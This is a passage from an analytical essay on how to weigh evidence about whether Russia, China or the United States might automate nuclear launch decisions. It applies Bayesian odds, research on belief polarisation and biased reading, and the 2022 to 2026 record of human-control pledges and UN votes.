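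Most of these authors don't decide what Russia's nuclear forces do. *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability is What States Make of It* (2023), which compares American and Russian discourse, points out that researchers have paid little attention to how the nuclear powers' policymakers understand AI. Putin's view of a journal article may matter more than the article itself, and nobody outside his circle is likely to know what that view is.

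### Scholars who meet foreigners

Scholars and former officials from rival countries often meet in unofficial dialogues, where nobody has authority to negotiate. Saltini drew on two such workshops. In the second, experts from all five treaty powers, including defence practitioners and people from private companies, worked through two fictional crises. Many chose traditional systems over AI, even for analysing data.

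This finding is useful for understanding how such people react to AI, but it is weak evidence about China or Russia because the players had no orders to follow and no commander who might punish them for ignoring a machine.

The larger problem is who attends these meetings. A Chinese scholar who is free to discuss nuclear command with foreigners has probably never seen the PLA's plans for it. If he says that Beijing would never automate a launch, he may be sincere but not know. A participant who did know would be unlikely to reveal a secret programme to foreigners. In either case the analyst would hear the same reassurance whether or not the programme existed, so it should change her estimate very little.

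Participants may also favour arms control more than their governments do. Long and Xu recommend unofficial dialogue as a first step towards binding treaties, and people who share that aim have more reason to accept an invitation to such talks. Others stay closer to the official position. After a workshop on machine learning in nuclear forces that SIPRI helped to organise, a Russian participant wrote for the Russian International Affairs Council that no "rule-based order" would be enough. He took the familiar Russian position that preventing incidents requires formal international law and agreements between states.

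Confidentiality helps people speak freely, but it means outsiders can't check who said what or how much the speaker knew. Analysts who distrust the Pentagon because it won't show its evidence should have a similar reservation about these meetings.

Dialogues clear up confusion over words better than articles do, because participants can ask each other what they mean. Shakirov says Russians lack a shared vocabulary for AI even among themselves, and Saltini found that the policy community is generally confused about what AI is. If a Russian colonel says "automated command" and means a faster radio network, a foreign scholar in a dialogue can find that out by asking him.

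### Secret intelligence and satellite images

US Defense Department reports are most useful for what outsiders can't see. For example, the Pentagon was the source of the judgement that China has probably loaded missiles into more than 100 new silos. Analysts such as Liang have few other sources for this kind of information.

The reports lead readers to think that China is preparing to launch faster. They contain much less about whether a machine could give the order, so they are better evidence for launch on warning than for automated launch. An analyst who infers automated launch from launch on warning has to supply the missing steps herself.

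Readers also can't check many of the Pentagon's claims. It often writes "probably" without saying whether it is relying on an intercepted message or an educated guess. Chinese officials accuse Washington of inventing pretexts for its own build-up. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the Pentagon does gain when Congress believes that China is becoming more dangerous. Secret intelligence can also be wrong without any dishonesty. Burr and Savranskaya presented the interviews with Soviet officials as evidence of an American intelligence failure.

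Satellite images avoid part of this problem because independent researchers can buy them and check one another's work. Kristensen and colleagues use them to track China's nuclear forces, and Podvig uses them to track Russian radars. But the images can't show whether a missile inside a closed silo has a warhead.

A new Chinese silo field makes a quick launch more plausible, but it would look the same from above whether the launch order came from Xi, an officer or a computer. Both sides can therefore agree about every silo in a satellite image and still disagree about automation.

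### Former Soviet officers

Hoffman, Thompson, and Hines and colleagues all relied on men who had built or run Soviet nuclear systems. These men knew things that satellites could not photograph, and many of them spoke after the collapse of the Soviet Union, which had kept them silent.

Korobushin and Surikov disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever installed an automatic trigger for Perimeter, so analysts on either side can cite one of them. An analyst who believes Korobushin will think such a trigger much more realistic than one who believes Surikov. Both men were in a position to know, but either might have had reasons to slant his account. Surikov, an engineer, may have wanted credit for a design he thought his superiors were foolish to refuse, while Korobushin, a general, may have wanted foreigners to think that nobody could safely attack his country.

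Podvig checks memories against documents from the time. The 1985 memo he published about a fully automatic system is better evidence than what either man recalled years later, because it was not written to impress an American interviewer.

Some accounts also rely on the same witnesses. Thompson and Podvig both drew on Yarynich, for example, so they are not fully independent when they agree that a person takes part in the launch. All the witnesses were describing a system of the 1980s. They can help explain why Soviet leaders wanted or feared automation, but not what Russia has done to Perimeter since.

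### What silence is worth

Saltini says that most of the literature on AI in nuclear command concerns the United States, which has been more open than its rivals about its military and nuclear strategies. She cites the Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons as an example. Much of what outsiders know about China comes from foreign analysts, hints in official documents and guesses based on China's general progress in technology. Russia is even less transparent, and analysts have to interpret remarks by senior officials, military doctrine and news from the defence industry.

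Her comparison covers five uses of AI: early warning, surveillance, decision support, targeting and secure communications. She lists official American sources for all five, official Chinese sources for three, and only experts for Russia.

These counts are a rough guide. She also lists official French sources for all five, but says information about AI in France's nuclear systems is scarce, because many of the official statements concern military AI in general. One of the Chinese entries only stresses the need to improve strategic early warning.

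An analyst can learn more from finding no evidence of a programme in an open country than in a secretive one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that she initially gives the United States and Russia each a 20% chance of having a secret programme to automate launch. She thinks an American programme would have an 80% chance of leaving some public trace, in a budget, a hearing or a newspaper, but a Russian one only a 10% chance. She searches thoroughly and finds no trace of either.

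Her estimate should fall to about 5% for the United States but only to about 18% for Russia. Neither country would show evidence of such a programme, but that would be reassuring only about the United States.

Higher-risk analysts can make the opposite mistake and treat secrecy as evidence of automation. Russia would presumably be just as secretive about a bunker staffed by officers with the right to refuse a launch order. In the example, finding no trace of a programme can lower the estimate slightly or leave it at 20%, but it can't raise it, because a country without a programme would leave no trace of one either.

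## How can the same evidence support opposite conclusions?

Russia's decision to keep Perimeter makes some Western analysts expect more automation and others less. They also disagree about how to read Xi's purges and China's new warning satellites. Sometimes one side is biased, but two people can also reason correctly from the same report and end up further apart, because they disagree about who produced it and why.

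### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, because the claim is true once for every nine times it is false. The rule is then

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the claim is true, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

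Suppose, with invented figures, that one analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a state plans automated launch and another thinks 50%. They then learn that the state has buried new communication cables to its missile fields, which they agree is twice as likely if the plan exists as if it doesn't. This doubles each analyst's odds, from 1:9 to 2:9 (18%) for the first and from 1:1 to 2:1 (67%) for the second.

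Both analysts now think the plan more likely, and the second's odds are still nine times the first's, so the cables have not polarised them, even though the gap between them has grown from 40 percentage points to more than 48. More evidence would eventually bring them together. After ten independent pieces of the same strength, they would be at 99.1% and 99.9%.

If two people agree on the likelihood ratio, they multiply their odds by the same number, so their odds move in the same direction even if they started far apart. If one person's odds rise and the other's fall, they must disagree about the ratio.

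### A pledge that drives two analysts apart

Now suppose that both analysts start at 30% and the state promises that humans will always control the decision to launch. These figures are also invented.

The trusting analyst thinks a state with no plan for automated launch has an 80% chance of making such a pledge, and a state with a plan only a 20% chance. Her likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.8, or 1/4. Her odds that the state has a plan therefore fall from 3:7 to 3:28, which lowers the probability from 30% to about 10%.

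The suspicious analyst thinks a state with a secret plan would want cover, so he gives it a 60% chance of making the pledge. He gives a state with nothing to hide a 40% chance, because he thinks it would see less need to say anything. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1.5, which raises his estimate to about 39%.

Both analysts' arithmetic is correct, and they may agree about much more than their answers suggest. Suppose both believe that governments are either candid or manipulative. A candid government has an 85% chance of making the pledge if it has no plan and a 15% chance if it has one. A manipulative government has a 35% chance if it has no plan and a 65% chance if it has one. The trusting analyst thinks this government has a 10% chance of being manipulative, and the suspicious analyst thinks 90%. Averaging over the two kinds of government, weighted by each analyst's probabilities,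 gives exactly the figures each used above.

They therefore disagree about the pledge only because they disagree about the government that made it. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that the government is manipulative should ignore the pledge because, on that estimate, it is equally likely whether or not the government has a plan.

*Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014), by the psychologists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp, sets out the general conditions under which the same evidence can rationally move two people's beliefs in opposite directions. It uses Bayesian networks, diagrams of how claims, causes and evidence affect one another. If the network contains only the claim and the evidence, and two people agree on how they are linked, both must revise their beliefs in the same direction. If it also contains something else that affects how the evidence should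 be read, such as the source's motives, correct reasoning can drive their beliefs apart. The paper applies this analysis to several earlier studies of polarisation and reports a new experiment in which people tended to revise their beliefs in the direction the model predicted.

Their work shows that polarisation can be rational, but not that any particular pair of analysts is being rational. There is also older research on how people reason badly.

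### How biased reading works

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 Stanford undergraduates, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it didn't. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with different laws. The researchers swapped the methods for half the students, so each method appeared with each result.

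Students rated the study that agreed with their view of the death penalty as better conducted and more convincing, whichever method it used. After reading both studies, supporters and opponents alike said they held their original views more strongly.

The biased ratings have held up better than the polarisation. Lord and his colleagues asked students how much their views had changed, but the students may not have known. When Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the work in 1993, they again found biased ratings, but little polarisation when they compared attitudes measured before and after the reading. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran three large survey experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. People on both sides generally moved in the direction of the evidence they read, even when they disliked it.

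If analysts are like the people in these experiments, they will judge hostile sources too harshly, but bias alone will seldom make them treat evidence for a claim as evidence against it. So when an analyst becomes more worried after hearing a reassuring pledge, it is worth asking what he believes about the government before accusing him of bias.

Lord and his colleagues accepted that it can be reasonable to doubt a study because it contradicts a great deal of other evidence. The students' mistake was to use a belief to decide which evidence was good, and then count the evidence they had accepted as new support for the belief. An analyst who is sure that China plans automated launch might dismiss a Chinese pledge as a trick, which could be reasonable. But he would be making the students' mistake if he then counted the "trick" as further evidence of the plan, because he judged the pledge to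 be a trick on the basis of his belief in the plan.

The political scientist Robert Jervis found the same habit among statesmen. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), he argued that they fit new information into the image they already hold of another country, often too quickly to notice that a different image would fit as well. He didn't think they could avoid having an image, since nobody can interpret an ambiguous act without some theory of what the actor is like.

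One of the best-known cases comes from Ole Holsti's 1962 study of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state. In 1956 the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles said he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs. That could be a sound point about Soviet labour. But if 1.2 million extra soldiers would also have alarmed him, no Soviet decision about the size of the army could have reassured him.

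### How to tell a different model from a bias

The Dulles case suggests checking any analyst's reasoning by asking how the opposite news would have changed their estimate. If a pledge raises an estimate, a refusal has to lower it. In the invented example, the likelihoods the two analysts gave for the pledge already determine what they must conclude from a refusal.

| Analyst | Before | After a pledge | After a refusal |
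|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 30% | 10% | 63% |
| Suspicious | 30% | 39% | 22% |

Each analyst's estimates after the two possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the analyst thought each outcome was, average to the initial 30%. Someone whose estimate would rise either way should have started higher. The suspicious analyst is consistent only if he is willing to say that a refusal would have been mildly reassuring, which many suspicious people would find hard.

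Lord and Lepper, with Elizabeth Preston, tested a similar remedy in 1984. They told some people to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way had it reached the opposite result. The second instruction reduced the bias much more than the first. An analyst can do even better by writing down the likelihoods before the news arrives, so that the result can't influence the estimates.

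Analysts can also test their reasoning by changing the name of the country. An analyst who thinks an unverifiable Chinese promise is worthless should be able to explain why an unverifiable French one is worth more. A good answer may be that France has a parliament and a press that might expose a broken promise, so a French government secretly planning to break one has more reason not to make it. But answering "because it is China" only restates the original belief.

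Finally, a belief about a source needs evidence that is independent of the question in dispute. The suspicious analyst might point to ten earlier pledges that the government broke. But if he calls the government manipulative only because he thinks it is planning automated launch, his reasoning is circular.

### Pledges of human control, 2022 to 2024

The diplomatic record on AI and nuclear weapons is useful for trying out these checks, because governments have made similar promises at different times and analysts have interpreted nearly all of them in two ways.

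| Occasion | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 pledge of human control | Made it, with Britain and France | Not a party | Not a party |
| May 2024 American call for matching pledges | Made the call | No matching pledge at the time | No matching pledge |
| September 2024 summit text | Endorsed it | Did not sign | Not invited |
| November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi | Affirmed human control | Affirmed human control | Not a party |
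| December 2025 UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | Against | Abstained | Against |

In a 2022 UN working paper, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan points out that the paper doesn't mention AI. He also reports that the original draft of an American declaration on military AI contained the same language, but that the published version didn't mention nuclear weapons.

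A Western reader will probably see the 2022 pledge as a sincere statement of old policy, and think the missing clause means little because the declaration was meant for many governments without nuclear weapons. A suspicious reader in Beijing could say that Washington made a promise nobody could check, then quietly removed it from the one document about AI. Western analysts would think this unfair, probably rightly, but some of them read Chinese documents the same way.

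On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said Washington would welcome the same pledge from China and Russia. For *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*, GZERO Media asked analysts at Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, about his statement. Alex Brideau didn't think Washington was accusing either country of planning anything. He suggested that Moscow might withhold a pledge because it wanted to add the subject to a longer list of issues to negotiate with Washington. Jeremy Chan thought China already agreed with the principle but might be reluctant to say so while the United States refused to rule out using nuclear weapons first.

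Others took China's reluctance more seriously. Chang treats its refusal that month as a sign that it will automate. The White House also said that summer that China had declined to commit itself. According to GZERO Media's *What We're Watching*, about 60 of the 100 countries at a summit on military AI in September adopted a text that included human control over nuclear weapons, but China did not.

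Then on 16 November Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States had still not adopted a no-first-use policy. China's agreement fits better with the idea that it had been bargaining or delaying than with the idea that it had been protecting a plan, though a government with a plan could also have decided that it would lose little by making a promise nobody can check.

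The statement is also narrower than the 2022 pledge. RSIS notes that it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and leaves out the use of AI in the rest of the command system. It is therefore some evidence against automated launch, with a likelihood ratio below 1. But it should hardly change an analyst's estimate of the risk from decision support, where the ratio is close to 1, because China could keep its word while software chose all the information that Xi saw.

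China's white paper of November 2025, which Saalman found vaguer than the Biden–Xi statement, can be read as a retreat. But GZERO Media quotes China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, also calling for human control of "relevant weapon systems" in March 2024, eight months before Xi met Biden. Beijing may simply have returned to its usual wording. That would still be slightly disappointing, because officials who wanted to emphasise Xi's promise could easily have repeated it in the white paper.

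### The UN vote of 2025

Mexico proposed the first UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, the General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It isn't legally binding, but it demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

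The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained. The earlier committee vote was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the opponents were the same except for the Central African Republic, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

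Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, sees the refusal of nuclear-armed states and some of their allies to support the text as a sign of "grave danger." All nine nuclear-armed states opposed it or abstained, so the group is right that the states that would have to obey the demand were the least willing to accept it.

The vote is much weaker as evidence that any one of them plans automated launch, because states had other reasons for withholding support. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against the text even though they have no nuclear weapons. Japan, which also has none, abstained and told the committee that the text had to balance the risks of AI with its opportunities, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an unofficial machine transcript.

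Countries' explanations of their votes are more useful than the votes alone. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered on behalf of all three Western nuclear powers, objected that the text said too little about the possible benefits of AI, but it also repeated the 2022 commitment to human control. Someone who knew only the vote might have thought that the United States had abandoned its policy.

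Russia made no such commitment when it explained its vote. According to the machine transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate called the resolution premature and said the nuclear states should discuss the matter first, as part of strategic stability in general. He also said countries had no shared definition of AI or of "human control", so any promise could be interpreted in different ways.

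The lower-risk reading is that Russia had a fair point. The phrase "human in the loop" leaves nearly everything undefined, and Switzerland, which voted for the resolution, also said the text neglected what was specific about human control of nuclear weapons. The higher-risk reading is that a government with a system like Perimeter has good reason to avoid any definition, because a definition might require it to say what the bunker crew is allowed to decide. Both readings are plausible. Russia also tends to resist UN texts on military AI in general, including one on autonomous weapons in the same session.

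Suppose, using invented figures, that Russia would have had a 95% chance of voting against the resolution if it planned automated launch and an 85% chance if it didn't. An analyst who had put the chance of such a plan at 30% should raise it to about 32% after Russia votes against.

China's abstention is no easier to interpret. In its commentary on the resolution, RSIS describes China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear states. A trusting analyst can say that China at least abstained when the United States voted against human control. A suspicious one can say that China had already affirmed the principle with Biden and still would not vote for it. But the same criticism could be made more strongly of the United States, which had also affirmed the principle and then voted against it.

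### The United States and China change places

The United States voted for a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US explanation that the text could lead to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over AI. The new administration disliked international regulation, but nothing in its explanation suggests that it had changed its mind about who should launch nuclear weapons.

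The reversal went further in September 2026. At a Security Council meeting, the American representative opposed global governance of AI, while China called for limits and close cooperation, according to the Russian technology site CNews. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, suggested that opposing global governance would help some major powers keep their technological lead. The exchange was about AI in general, not nuclear command.

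China refused international limits on AI in 2024, and the United States did so in 2026. Few Western analysts would treat the American refusal as good evidence of a plan to automate nuclear launch, so they should be careful about interpreting China's refusal that way. A simpler explanation is that the country with more to lose from a rule tends to oppose it.

Russia has meanwhile promoted its own AI resolution, which a General Assembly committee adopted in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. CNews reports that the text explicitly excludes military uses. The committee deals with economic matters, so a text written for it would probably have left weapons out, though an analyst could still read the exclusion as Russia keeping its weapons off the agenda.

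### Does Beijing want rules so that it can break them?

China's calls for limits have also drawn suspicion. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write that Beijing favours AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". They argue that American courts and companies would more or less obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure China's didn't. They compare the cheating they expect with German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of arms-control agreements.

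They have a serious argument about verification. An inspector can count missiles, but the same AI model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could count. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote the section containing this argument, though not the one containing the claim about cheating.) If cheating is easy to hide and one side is much more willing to cheat, a treaty could leave the honest side worse off.

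This supports the view that China could cheat, but it is weaker support for the view that China wants a treaty in order to cheat. Dodge and Hochberg's evidence about China itself mostly concerns trade agreements, where breaking the rules brings money. Their second explanation for China's position is that China is behind in AI models and chips and would gain if everyone slowed down. A country in that position would want limits even if it planned to obey them, so analysts can infer little from China's enthusiasm for limits about whether it would cheat.

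The claim also applies poorly to nuclear command, which isn't the subject of their paper. Promising human control wouldn't require Washington to give up anything it wants, because that is already American policy. China would therefore gain no advantage from holding the United States to such a promise. And a government that wanted to hide behind unverifiable promises could have made an ideal one in May 2024, when the United States was publicly asking for it. China held back for six months, then abstained at the UN a year later.

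Chang's argument and this one can't both be right about the same promise. Chang treats China's refusal to limit AI in nuclear launch as evidence that automated launch is more likely. By Bayes' rule, China's support for the same limits would then have to be evidence that it is less likely. An analyst may believe that China seeks weak rules on AI in general and also resists rules on nuclear command, but she needs a separate reason for each belief. She could attribute both to Chinese hostility after the event, but she could not have predicted either from it.

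A suspicious analyst could still defend a likelihood ratio slightly above 1 for Chinese pledges if he thought Beijing had learned from 2024 that refusals attract attention. He could test this belief about the source by looking at what China does with other unverifiable promises. He would also have to find the earlier refusal somewhat reassuring.

### When silence is evidence

Russia has never matched the other four treaty powers' pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear launch. Its silence is evidence that it plans to automate launch only to the extent that it would have been more likely to make a pledge if it had no such plan. How much more likely depends on whether anyone asked for one, and on what else Russia might have hoped to gain by staying quiet.

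Take an analyst who starts at 30%, again with invented figures.

- If nobody has asked the state for a pledge and it has no occasion to make one, it will be silent whether or not it has a plan. She should stay at 30%.
- If the state has been asked but likes to hold back concessions, it might stay silent 90% of the time with a plan and 60% without one. Her estimate should rise to 39%.
- If nearly every innocent state answers such a request, so that only 10% stay silent without a plan, the same silence should take her to 79%.

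Russia's absence from the September 2024 text belongs with the first case, because the organisers did not invite it. Its failure to answer the American call in May 2024 is closer to the second. Brideau's explanation, that Moscow wanted to negotiate over it, fits what Russia told the UN a year and a half later, when it objected to separating nuclear AI from strategic stability. An analyst who puts Russia in the third case has to explain why Moscow would reassure Washington without getting anything in return while Washington was arming Ukraine against it.

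She also shouldn't count the same silence several times. If Russia has decided not to discuss the subject, its silence at three meetings reflects that one decision, so the second and third meetings add almost no new evidence.

RSIS raises a similar problem with published AI policies. Neither the American AI Action Plan nor China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, both from July 2025, discusses AI in nuclear command, and RSIS asks whether this reflects inattention or deliberate ambiguity. The Chinese plan doesn't mention military AI at all, so its omission of nuclear launch is unsurprising. The American plan also omits the subject, although Washington had publicly committed to human control in 2022 and repeated the pledge in October 2025, so the same omission in China's plan is weak evidence that China lacks such a commitment.

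An omission is more informative when it departs from past practice, but even then it can mislead. China's defence white papers had regularly repeated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but the 2013 edition left it out. James Acton, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, asked in the *New York Times* whether China was changing its position. He was right to ask, because such an omission would be more likely if the policy were changing. Yao Yunzhu, a Chinese general, replied that China's position was not changing and attributed the omission to the paper's new format. The next white paper restated the promise.

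The opposite error did much more damage before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. American intelligence analysts believed that Saddam Hussein had hidden weapons of mass destruction. Jervis argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that they paid too little attention to what they weren't finding, because a lack of evidence fitted their belief that Iraq was good at concealment. That belief was reasonable, since Iraq had deceived inspectors before. But as with Russian secrecy, it could only make the missing evidence less reassuring, not turn it into a sign that the weapons were there.
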